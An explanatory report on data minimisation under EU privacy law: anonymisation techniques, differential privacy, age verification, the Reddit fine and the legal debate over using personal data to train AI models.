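A model that performs well on average can perform badly for a minority, and a limit on data can widen the gap. Suppose a firm making speech recognition software collects only 6,300 recordings, 5,670 from speakers with the majority accent and 630 from speakers with a regional one. Assume the software learns each accent only from its own speakers and that the error for each accent follows the curve in the worked example. The avoidable error is then about 0.013 for the majority accent and 0.040 for the regional one, three times as high. One more recording of the regional accent would reduce that group's error 27 times as much as one more majority recording would reduce the majority's.

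The firm could apply the threshold to each group separately and collect 6,300 recordings from each. That would equalise the error, but if the minority is a tenth of the population, each of its members would be nine times as likely as a member of the majority to have to supply a recording. Biega and colleagues thought it plausible that marginalised groups would have to give up more privacy to get the same service, although they didn't test this. Ganesh and colleagues add that minimisation tends to delete data resembling the majority's, because it is redundant, which leaves people in the minority more exposed if the remaining data leaks.

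Biega and Finck, among others, think that the requirement for data to be "adequate" can mean collecting more of it, particularly where a model is inaccurate for people who are underrepresented in its training data. They also note that firms may need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check whether a model treats groups unequally. A firm that deletes this data to comply with data minimisation may no longer be able to detect unequal treatment.

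## Techniques for collecting and holding less

A firm that knows how much data its system needs can cut the rest when collecting data, making predictions, training a model or storing data. Cutting it earlier is safer. Staab and colleagues sort techniques by whether they reduce the data before or after it leaves the person, and they regard corrections late in a system's life as failed attempts at minimisation.

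One broad definition of minimisation is any change that gives a potential attacker less information. Encrypting a file that a firm had no reason to hold meets that definition but not the legal rule.

### Coarser answers on the form

A firm can drop a field entirely, but it often needs part of the information. A travel insurer that sets prices by age and region, for example, could ask for an age band and the first three digits of the postcode instead of the exact age and full postcode. The table shows six invented customers before and after this change, with each customer's most recent claim.

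| Customer | Age before | Postcode before | Age after | Postcode after | Last claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 10115 | 30–39 | 101 | Lost luggage |
| B | 37 | 10119 | 30–39 | 101 | Broken leg |
| C | 36 | 10178 | 30–39 | 101 | Cancelled flight |
| D | 68 | 12043 | 60–69 | 120 | Heart attack |
| E | 61 | 12047 | 60–69 | 120 | Heart attack |
| F | 66 | 12049 | 60–69 | 120 | Heart attack |

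Before the change, every customer has a unique combination of age and postcode, and afterwards each shares theirs with two others. Engineers call a table k-anonymous if every such combination appears at least k times. Here k is 3, so someone who knows only a customer's age and postcode has a one-in-three chance of picking the right row.

Bands drawn by hand can make a model's predictions less accurate, for example if the risk rises sharply at 65 and the band runs from 60 to 69. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, derived the bands from the model instead. They took a finished model, recorded its predictions for a set of people, and trained a decision tree to reproduce them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether someone is over 64, and the cut-offs in these tests became the edges of the bands.

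They then replaced each test record with a typical member of its group and counted how many of the model's predictions stayed the same. If more stayed the same than the firm required, they removed the tree's lowest level, which merged some bands. If too few did, they restored one field at a time to full detail, starting with the field whose coarsening hid the least information relative to the accuracy lost. The method works on existing systems because it doesn't retrain the model or need the original training data.

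One test used an American survey and a neural network that predicted people's happiness in their marriages. Without changing any predictions, the researchers could drop marital status and record general happiness only as "very happy" or not. When they let 2% of predictions change, they could also merge race into two groups, work status into five, and ages from 0 to 89 into 54 bands.

Privacy improved much more in the second case. An attacker who knew all of someone's answers would on average have had a 79% chance of picking out their record from the original 2,446 test records. Coarsening that left every prediction unchanged lowered the chance only to 77%, but the 2% allowance lowered it to about 5%. The number of distinct records fell from 2,085 to 222.

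That last result probably depends on how a firm applies the method. A form with 54 age bands and an exact number of children would leave far more than 222 combinations among 2,446 people, so the low risk seems to describe records that software has already replaced with typical ones. Goldsteen and colleagues propose either putting bands on the form or having software coarsen the answers. With bands on the form, people never reveal their exact details. Software can merge more of the answers, but people have to trust it with those details.

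The 2% also measures agreement with the model, not with the correct answers. This network was right only about 67% of the time, so a firm could preserve nearly all the network's predictions and still have a weak reason for collecting the data.

Staab and colleagues point out that the method needs fully detailed records before it can find the bands. Staab and other researchers have since developed a much faster version that needs fewer detailed records. Each time it splits a group, it weighs accuracy against what an attacker could infer.

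### Asking only what one decision needs

A form that asks for less precise answers still asks everyone the same questions, although the facts needed for a decision vary from person to person. Suppose a lender awards up to 50 points for income, 30 for low debts and 20 for time in the same job, and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant with 5 points for income can reach at most 55, so the lender can refuse after one question. An applicant with 45 for income and 25 for debts has already passed and needn't mention their job. An applicant with 30 for income and 20 for debts has to answer all three questions.

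Tran and Fioretto's *Data Minimization at Inference Time* extends this idea to machine-learning models, which have no visible points table. As Staab and colleagues describe it, the method includes or leaves out each field depending on how certain the model already is. The firm must decide how much certainty is enough. A lower threshold means fewer questions but more decisions that the missing answers would have changed. Goldsteen and colleagues suggest letting people choose the order of the questions. An applicant who would rather not reveal an illness could leave that question until last and might never have to answer it.

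This fits the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Mousse*, where the railway could ask for a passenger's gender only when a particular service required it. But people near the threshold must disclose the most, and the number of questions also reveals something about the applicant. Anyone who learns that the lender stopped after asking about income knows that the applicant earns very little. The firm also still needs complete records from some earlier applicants to train the model.

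Encryption can protect the answers a firm still collects. With fully homomorphic encryption, the firm computes on scrambled data and returns a scrambled result that only the customer can read. Staab and colleagues report that this works for predictions, but that training on encrypted data is still limited to simple models. The customer still has to send every field, so the technique protects the data but doesn't reduce how much is needed.

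### Training without a central file

Federated learning lets a firm train a model on data that stays on people's devices. A keyboard company, for example, could send its current word-prediction model to a million phones. Each phone adjusts its copy using what its owner has typed and sends back only the adjustments. The company averages them, updates the model and sends it out again.

In federated learning, the company never receives the messages, but it can sometimes reconstruct them. According to Staab and colleagues, a curious firm can extract entire training examples from one person's adjustments to the model. Firms therefore often add cryptography that reveals only the combined total, along with differential privacy, which limits what can be learned from the finished model. Federated learning does not limit the data a firm collects when people later use the model.

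Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. A procedure A, which includes some randomness, satisfies it if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one row and any set of outcomes O,

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's row can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an observer can hardly tell whether the person took part. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 10% chance without someone's data could have up to about a 27% chance with it.

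For example, an employer might use coin tosses to find out how many of its 1,000 employees are looking for another job. Each employee secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who is looking says "yes" with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for someone who isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero.

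If 350 people say "yes", the employer can estimate the true share of job-seekers. The coins alone would make 25% of the answers "yes", and each percentage point of job-seekers adds half a point to that figure, so the estimate is 20%. The coin tosses typically make this estimate about 2.7 points too high or too low. To cut that error to a tenth, the employer would have to ask 100,000 people.

In this version, called local differential privacy, the employer never learns any individual's true answer, but it has to question many more people to get the same accuracy. The central version is more accurate because the firm collects the true data and adds randomness only during training. This version protects people from anyone who studies the finished model, but not from the firm itself or a thief who copies its database.

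Central differential privacy can work against minimisation because the firm needs more training data to offset the added randomness, which makes the database a bigger target. Staab and colleagues conclude that differential privacy only partly meets the legal requirement. They also warn that its guarantee covers attempts to learn whether someone's record was in the data, but not other attacks, such as reconstructing deleted values.

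### Deleting and coding stored data

Automatic deletion works if every record carries its purpose and the date or event that triggers its deletion. A nightly program can then delete expired records. Copies are harder to delete because they end up in backups, test databases and support queues like the one that exposed Discord users' identity photos. One solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, provided nobody has kept the key.

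Staab and colleagues note that training on less data protects the stored data only if the firm replaces its original database with the smaller one.

A firm that can't delete a record yet can pseudonymise it, but the code that replaces the name has to be hard to reverse. If a shop runs each customer's ten-digit phone number through a public hash function, which scrambles it into a code, a thief can try all ten billion possible numbers in minutes. Adding a secret key to the calculation fixes this, as long as the shop stores the key separately from the records.

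For years it was unclear whether coded data is still personal data for someone without the key. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines in January 2025 that treated it as personal, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). That September, in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), the Court of Justice took the view that the answer depended more on who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had gathered comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive them.

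The Court held that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The board still had to tell commenters about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because the board itself could identify them when it collected their comments.

### When data becomes anonymous

The EDPB turned this ruling into a test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Data is anonymous for an organisation if it doesn't relate to a person, or if the organisation can't identify that person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but need not be zero. A means of identification doesn't count if using it would be impossible, take disproportionate time, money or labour, or break the law.

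The EDPB is cautious about these exceptions. It assumes people obey the law unless there is concrete evidence to the contrary, such as earlier breaches. A promise in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and a firm shouldn't rely on a recipient's lack of motive. If the recipient may well pass the data to someone who could identify people, the data can be personal for the recipient too. A firm also can't make its customer records anonymous by hiring an analyst, because an analyst working on its behalf has to treat the data as the firm would.

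The guidelines add three technical criteria, which the insurer's coarsened table illustrates. One is that the data shouldn't contain a combination of values that belongs to only one person. Customers A, B and C fail this criterion because each made a different claim, so their rows are still unique. D, E and F pass because their rows are identical.

Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* explains that nobody should be able to link a record in anonymous data to the same person's record in another dataset. For example, matching a customer's record to an airline's list of passengers who lost their luggage, with ages and addresses, might be enough to identify the customer.

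Finally, nobody should be able to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. The older group fails this test. A neighbour who knows that E is a customer, and knows E's age and address, learns that E had a heart attack without knowing which row is E's. K-anonymity doesn't prevent this. A stricter standard, l-diversity, requires several different sensitive values in each group, but in a table this small it would make the rows unique again.

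Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous. If data fails one, the firm has to look further, and whether the data is anonymous may depend on who could obtain it. The neighbour's inference works only if the neighbour knows that E is in the table. In the EDPB's example of a research institute with a table of diagnoses, much depends on whether anyone likely to obtain the table would know which patients it includes. A firm can instead assume that anyone might have any identifying information. This is simpler and safer, but it may classify some anonymous data as personal.

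General knowledge doesn't count as an inference about an individual. Someone told that green is a popular colour may guess that Connor likes green, but the statement isn't Connor's personal data. For harder cases, the EDPB suggests producing the result with and without one person's records. If both results support the same conclusion, that conclusion doesn't come from the person's data. This is essentially the comparison that defines differential privacy.

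Totals can also reveal an individual's data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. According to an internal report, there are six engineers, and five of them, who make up one team, earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, but people who can't see the internal report can't work out anyone's salary from the published total.

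Synthetic data, which a model generates to resemble real records, has to pass the same test. Staab and colleagues warn that the model may memorise real people's data, especially when it is trained on few records.

The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster. Its consultation has closed, but the guidelines aren't final. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write the relative test into the GDPR, according to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Member state governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so for now the test rests on the Court's rulings.

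### Reddit and the missing age check

The discussion site Reddit broke the law by collecting too little information about its users' ages. Its terms banned children under 13, but it did nothing to check ages until July 2025, according to *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026), published by the UK regulator, the ICO. The ICO estimated that a large number of under-13s were using the site and fined Reddit in February 2026.

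The ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026) shows that the fine was for breaching the rules on lawful processing, children's consent and impact assessments, not data minimisation. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*, Reddit had no legal basis for using these children's data. Their consent was invalid without a parent's authorisation, they had no contract because Reddit didn't offer them its service, and their interests outweighed Reddit's. Because Reddit had not collected their ages, everything else it did with their data was unlawful.

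The ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit became final when Reddit withdrew its appeal in December 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). The company still disagrees with the decision (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*).

Of the obvious ways to check users' ages, asking them collects the least data, but the ICO considers this too easy to bypass where children may be at risk. Addleshaw Goddard reports that privacy regulators from several countries tested almost 900 websites and apps that children use and got around the age checks on 72% of them, most often where users declared their own age. The ICO also allows services to give every user the full protections of its children's code, which would make age checks unnecessary. Services with a minimum age can't do this, because they have to keep younger children out.

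Stronger age checks need a face or a document. Since July 2025, Reddit has used the vendor Persona to check the age of UK users who want to see adult content, using a selfie or an official identity document. Reddit says it doesn't receive the photo and keeps only the result and the birthdate the user gave, according to Samaa TV's *Reddit hit with £14.5m penalty in UK data scandal*. This division is sensible, though it relies on Persona deleting the photos. Keeping the birthdate makes most sense for a 16-year-old, who will later become eligible for adult content. Once Reddit has verified that someone is an adult, the result alone should be enough to give them access.

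### Proving "over 18" and nothing else

A digital credential can avoid creating a new store of documents. An issuer that already knows someone's date of birth, such as a bank or a passport office, sends signed statements to their phone, including "over 18". The issuer combines each statement with a random number, scrambles the result and signs the list of scrambled values, so that the phone can reveal one statement at a time.

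When a website asks for proof that a user is over 18, the phone sends the "over 18" statement, its random number and the signed list. The website scrambles the statement and number the same way the issuer did, finds the match in the list and checks the issuer's signature. It can't unscramble the other entries because it doesn't have their random numbers. The phone also signs a fresh challenge with a key that never leaves the phone, so a thief can't reuse a copied credential elsewhere. The website learns that the user is over 18 and who issued the credential, but not the user's name or birthday, and the issuer doesn't have to know which website asked.

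The signature and the phone's key work like a serial number. If two websites receive the same ones, they can tell that the same person visited both. To prevent this, the issuer can supply a batch of single-use credentials, but it could still recognise its own signatures if a website shared them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone proves that it holds a valid signature without revealing the signature, so neither the websites nor the issuer can match the visits.

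Stronger privacy makes cheating harder to catch. The credential proves only that an adult obtained it, so a teenager can use a parent's phone. An adult could also answer requests for strangers, and if the proofs can't be linked, it is hard to see that hundreds of people are relying on one credential. Issuers can limit how often a phone may use its credentials, and phones can require a fingerprint each time, but neither stops an adult who is willing to help someone cheat.

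Credentials also exclude people without official documents, and a website can undo the benefit by asking for a name as well. If the visitor has an account, the site's operator may already know who they are.

An "over 18" credential would have been the wrong way for Reddit to avoid the breach that cost it £14.47 million. Reddit had to tell 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds, and requiring proof of adulthood would have shut out the 13- to 17-year-olds it was allowed to admit. An "over 13" credential would work technically, but many 13-year-olds have no bank account or passport, so a school or parent would have to vouch for them. If a parent does, someone has to check that the adult really is the parent, which means collecting data about two people instead of one.

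## What personal data AI developers may gather for training

Developers of large language models get much of their training text by web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The pages contain names, addresses, opinions and details of health problems that people posted for other reasons, sometimes decades ago. A developer usually can't find all these people to ask for their consent, so it relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis instead. Both this basis and the data minimisation rule limit the developer to the data it needs.

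Neither rule gives a clear answer for a general-purpose model, which has no single task and might learn something useful from nearly any page. Regulators have therefore had to decide how specific the developer's stated purpose must be and what counts as "necessary" for that purpose.

### From Grok to Opinion 28/2024

In May 2024 the social network X began using its European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the EU, asked the Irish High Court in August to stop the training. X agreed not to use the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that promise permanent, so the court never ruled on the training. The Commission then asked the EDPB for an opinion that all the EU's authorities could follow.

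In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, the EDPB accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interest if they pass the usual three-step test. A developer that can't yet list a model's uses should describe the type of model, the functions it expects the model to have and whatever it already knows about who will use it. In 2026 the EDPB added that such a developer should say in broader terms what the model is for, such as whether the aim is commercial or scientific and whether outsiders will use it.

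This is much less than the EDPB's predecessor demanded in 2013, when it rejected "future research" as too vague. "A commercial language model for the public" is an accurate description, but it doesn't exclude any web page. The purpose therefore can't limit how much a developer collects in the way that a train journey limits what a railway can ask for on a booking form.

The opinion says that personal data isn't necessary if the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that doesn't involve any. Authorities should also ask whether the amount of personal data is proportionate to the aim. A firm building a fraud detector can use the learning curves described earlier to answer this. For a general assistant, it is more useful to ask which kinds of personal data the developer could leave out.

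### Models trained on unlawful data

The Irish regulator had also asked what happens to a model if its developer processed the training data unlawfully. The EDPB distinguished three situations.

If a developer breached data protection law in training a model and keeps using it while it still contains personal data, the data protection authority must decide case by case whether training and use have separate purposes, and how far the breach makes the later use unlawful.

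A company that uses another developer's model is responsible for its own processing and should first make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. A finding by a court or an authority that the training broke the law would be a clear warning. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model should presumably check more carefully than a shop that uses a model to write product descriptions.

If the developer makes the model anonymous before using it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the earlier breach doesn't affect it. When customers later type personal data into the system, that is new processing under the law.

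That third answer seems to let a developer break the law, clean up the model and keep the benefit, but the developer must first show that the chance of extracting training data from the model, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant. This is difficult because large models sometimes memorise passages. The authority can also still act against the original breach by fining the developer, restricting its processing or ordering it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If the developer can't separate that part, the authority can, where proportionate, order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, much as the FTC has done in the United States.

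### The scraping guidelines

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* give the most detailed advice on what to collect. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, so the wording may change. They cover private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI, hire someone else to do it, or obtain a dataset that another organisation has already scraped. A company in the last group is responsible for its own use of the data, so it can't leave minimisation to whoever scraped it. The guidelines don't cover companies that train on data they already hold about their own users.

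The EDPB acknowledges that limiting personal data while scraping at scale is a major challenge, and says that data minimisation "does not prohibit" training on large volumes of data. But a developer must assess its needs before scraping begins, to avoid collecting personal data that training doesn't require. The volume of data therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a developer complies.

The table summarises the measures that the EDPB lists.

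| Stage | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Consider synthetic data; set precise collection criteria; map the data it expects to find; filter out unneeded categories such as bank transactions and locations; leave out sites that typically hold such data or are mainly for minors; leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping |
| During collection | Filter out data with a recognisable format, such as phone and social security numbers |
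| After collection | Where feasible, replace real data with synthetic data, or anonymise or pseudonymise it; delete special categories of data as soon as it finds them |
| During training and use | Test whether anyone can extract sensitive data from the model; filter and monitor its output |

### A crawler for home repairs

Suppose a Dutch firm with ten employees wants to train a small model to answer questions about home repairs. It has a list of 2,000 websites, including manufacturers' manuals, trade magazines, hobby blogs and forums.

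The firm has a narrower purpose than the developer of a general assistant, so it can set its crawler to stay on the listed sites and copy only Dutch-language pages about repairs. The EDPB calls this targeted scraping. In untargeted scraping, a crawler follows every link it finds, and its owner may have little idea whose data it is collecting.

The firm then removes, say, 300 sites that disallow crawlers in a file called robots.txt, 50 that require a login, and 10 that are mainly for school pupils, which leaves 1,640. If the best plumbing forum is among the 300, the firm can ask its owner for permission.

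Manuals and magazines contain hardly any personal data, so the firm could train a first version on those alone and test it on a few hundred repair questions. If adding the forums improves the answers, the firm has some evidence that it needs them. Even then, it needs only the advice, so the crawler can copy the text of each message without the username, profile or photo.

Some personal data will still get through. A filter that looks for ten digits beginning with 06 removes most Dutch mobile numbers, but it also removes some boiler part numbers, which should stay in this model's training data. The filter misses descriptions such as "ask Jan in the blue house next to the church". Software that recognises names could replace "Jan" with a placeholder before training, but anyone in the village could probably still identify him from the description of his house.

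A harder case is a forum message asking how to fit a handrail for the writer's mother, who has Parkinson's disease. If the writer is identifiable, the mother probably is too, and the message contains health data about her that the firm did not seek. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing this data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but neither the mother nor the writer has given it to the firm.

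The EDPB's suggested solution relies on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can help developers if the scraping resembles what a search engine does in relevant ways, any sensitive data is incidental, it is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the pages contain such data, and the developer takes the measures in the table to keep that data from spreading.

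The repair firm can meet the last three conditions, but the first is doubtful. A search engine points to a page that still exists, and it can remove the link when someone complains, but the EDPB says a developer can't easily delete personal data from a model it has already trained. The EDPB also says the judgment is not a general exemption, and leaves each developer to work out whether its crawler is similar enough. A ten-person firm would find that hard to do with confidence.

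The same difficulty affects objections. If Jan objects before the firm trains the model on his messages, the firm can delete them. After training, it may only be able to stop the model from outputting them. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people can join before the scraping starts, but this would help only those who know about the crawler. The firm can at least publish the site addresses and collection dates, which the EDPB considers good practice.

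### What the measures leave open

A developer building a model for every language and subject can apply the same filters, but it can't restrict its crawler to one subject. The EDPB says that narrowing the collection criteria, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial" for necessity, but it doesn't say how narrow they have to be for a general model. In practice the rule becomes a list of exclusions. An authority can enforce the list fairly easily by checking whether a crawler visited dating sites or school forums, but the list doesn't limit the total amount of data collected.

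The draft also doesn't clearly separate legal duties from additional measures. In the last step of the legitimate-interest test, a developer whose interests don't outweigh people's rights can add mitigating measures to change the result, but the EDPB says these must go beyond what the law already requires. The draft lists excluding sensitive sources as both a minimisation measure and a mitigating one, so a developer can't tell whether leaving out a patients' forum counts as mitigation or only complies with Article 5.

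The EDPB gives two examples, and most developers fall somewhere between them. A company that collects large numbers of public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without taking any measures to protect the data or prevent misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. The developer of a text generator may generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible material that people manifestly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights.

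Robots.txt is also an imperfect guide to people's wishes. The website's operator writes the file and may care more about advertising revenue or licence fees than about the privacy of people who post there. The EDPB says the absence of such a file doesn't amount to consent, but it treats a site's ban on scraping as a sign that its users wouldn't expect developers to take their data.

### OpenAI in Italy and Meta in Cologne

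Cases about AI training have so far dealt more with the legal basis than with the amount of data.

Italy's Garante briefly forced ChatGPT offline in the country in spring 2023. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not informed people properly, had failed to report a data breach to it and had no way of checking users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The fine would have given developers little guidance on minimisation even if the court had upheld it, because the Garante objected to how OpenAI had justified its use of the data, not to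 the quantity.

The German case addressed the question more directly. Meta planned to start using public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users to train its models on 27 May 2025. It had paused a similar plan a year earlier at the Irish regulator's request, then resumed after adding filters, clearer notices and a simpler objection form. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the higher regional court in Cologne for an injunction.

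The court refused it on 23 May 2025. It held that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive alternative, because training requires large amounts of data that nobody can reliably and completely anonymise. In weighing the interests, it considered that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta said it would remove identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. The judges acknowledged that the posts would contain some sensitive data and data about other people, including minors.

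That reasoning helps developers a great deal, because if "large amounts" are necessary and any reduction makes the model a little worse, almost no smaller dataset will be equally effective. The judges didn't need to find out whether half the posts would have been enough, but they were deciding an urgent application on a provisional view of the facts, and a full trial could examine that question. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a Dutch foundation's application against Meta because it wasn't urgent, so that ruling didn't settle the question either.

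Objecting also protects only people who have an account. Someone who appears in a friend's public post may never learn of the training and cannot control the friend's post through Meta's settings.

### Article 88c, deleted and brought back

The European Commission wanted to settle the argument about the legal basis through legislation. Its *Digital Omnibus* of 19 November 2025, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR. Companies could have relied on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI, unless another law required consent or people's own interests outweighed the company's. The safeguards included data minimisation when developers choose sources and when they train and test a model, and an unconditional right for people to object.

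ZTFR's commentary *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the proposed article "clarifies, but it does not transform". Developers already relied on legitimate interest, and they would still have had to pass the balancing test. The lawyer Lokke Moerel of Morrison & Foerster was more critical. According to White, she argued that the Commission's proposals for AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify".

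Member states' governments first removed the article, and their second draft, dated 15 April 2026, explicitly rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The next draft, in May, also left it out, along with two of the Commission's three other main changes to the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that most of what remained had moved into explanatory recitals and EDPB guidance. The governments were due to agree a position in late June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). AAVIT, one of more than 30 industry associations that had signed an appeal about the package, welcomed the delay.

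Ireland took over the Council's presidency on 1 July, and by September a leaked Irish draft contained the idea again, now as Article 88bis. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that ambassadors examined a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a revised text on 21 October. The Council circulated it as document 14756/26. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Germany's known complaints were mostly about other matters, including trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

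According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the new article would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models, though the balancing test would still apply. Every use of personal data for AI would require safeguards and be subject to the right to object in Article 21, whatever its legal basis.

The Council also wants a narrow exception for special categories of data. Developers couldn't collect such data deliberately, but their training sets could contain incidental remnants of it. They would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. This is close to the EDPB's four conditions but drops the comparison to a search engine, so the repair firm would no longer have to work out whether it resembles one.

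Another proposed article, 25a, could matter just as much for training data. If a developer buys pseudonymised data and can't identify the people behind it, the data wouldn't count as personal for that developer. Data minimisation wouldn't apply to the developer's copy, but the seller would still have to comply with it.

### Whether Article 5 would still apply

Article 88bis concerns the legal basis for processing, which doesn't replace the principles in Article 5. Adding the article to the GDPR therefore wouldn't by itself make a home address necessary for a chatbot. Cornelißen's account describes no exemption from Article 5. The Council's text also refers to Article 24, which requires controllers to take measures to comply with the whole regulation, including data minimisation.

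The European Trade Union Committee for Education pointed out in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the leaked Irish draft had dropped the Commission's protections on data minimisation, transparency and objection, as well as an exclusion for children. The minimisation clause mattered because it applied the principle to developers' choice of sources, the stage when it does the most good. Without the clause, the advice to minimise at that stage rests on the EDPB's guidelines, which aren't binding. The ordinary right to object is also weaker than the unconditional one the Commission proposed, since a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

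The privacy group noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would in effect presume that AI companies' interests prevail, even for old chats and for people who have never used an AI product. It adds that the references to Articles 21 and 24 only repeat companies' existing duties.

The last point is right, but the duties in Article 5 also continue without a reminder. Article 88bis would not obviously stop the Court of Justice from limiting training data as it limited Meta's advertising data in *Schrems*. Max Schrems's description of the result as "almost no limits" therefore goes too far.

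noyb's concern is more convincing as a prediction about enforcement. If courts read the article as a sign that lawmakers favour AI training, the balancing test will become easier to pass, and minimisation will have to do more of the work. It is badly suited to that for general-purpose models, because nobody has agreed on how to measure what they need. The article also covers the operation of AI as well as its development, so a firm might invoke it whenever it runs customer data through an AI tool.

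In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the Commission's clause on the condition that the law included safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The Council's version keeps the clause but leaves out most of the specific safeguards.

Industry groups wanted more from the reform. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Sweden's main employers' organisation, Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's earlier retreat a step in completely the wrong direction. Several associations urged governments in a September letter, IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), to restore the package's original aims of regulatory balance and competitiveness.

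*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry in one country. Companies can already use data this way lawfully if they pass the balancing test, so part of the opposition is to the existing law.

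None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, before it can negotiate with the Council. In June, a joint draft report by two of its committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, as weakening privacy. The camps still disagreed widely in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

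### Collecting sensitive data to detect bias

The need to check models for discrimination, which Biega and Finck raised, is one argument for collecting more data.

Crude filtering can cause bias. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a large web dataset whose creators had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. They found in 2021 that the blocklist had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, much of which wasn't personal data. A scraper that skips all patients' forums would protect the patients, but a model trained on its data might contain less information about living with a rare disease. Removing only names and contact details from such a forum loses less information than removing the topic, but it also leaves more of the patients' stories in the dataset.

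Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that score creditworthiness or rank job applicants, process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access, use safeguards such as pseudonymisation, not share the data with other parties, and record why they needed it. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

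Suppose a bank wants to check whether its credit model wrongly rates members of an ethnic minority as bad risks more often than other customers. It takes customers who repaid their loans and counts how many of them the model had marked as likely defaulters. If this error rate is around 10%, a sample of 400 from each group would measure the gap between the groups to within about four percentage points. With 1,600 from each group, the margin would be about two points. Even if the bank has 200,000 customers, it needs to know the ethnicity of only 800 or 3,200 of them, depending on the precision it wants.

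In this case, the fairness argument supports collecting a fairly small, specific set of data, but not asking every loan applicant about their ethnicity or searching the web for it. Volunteers could supply the data, but they may differ from people who don't volunteer, and the developer might need data on nearly every member of a very small minority.

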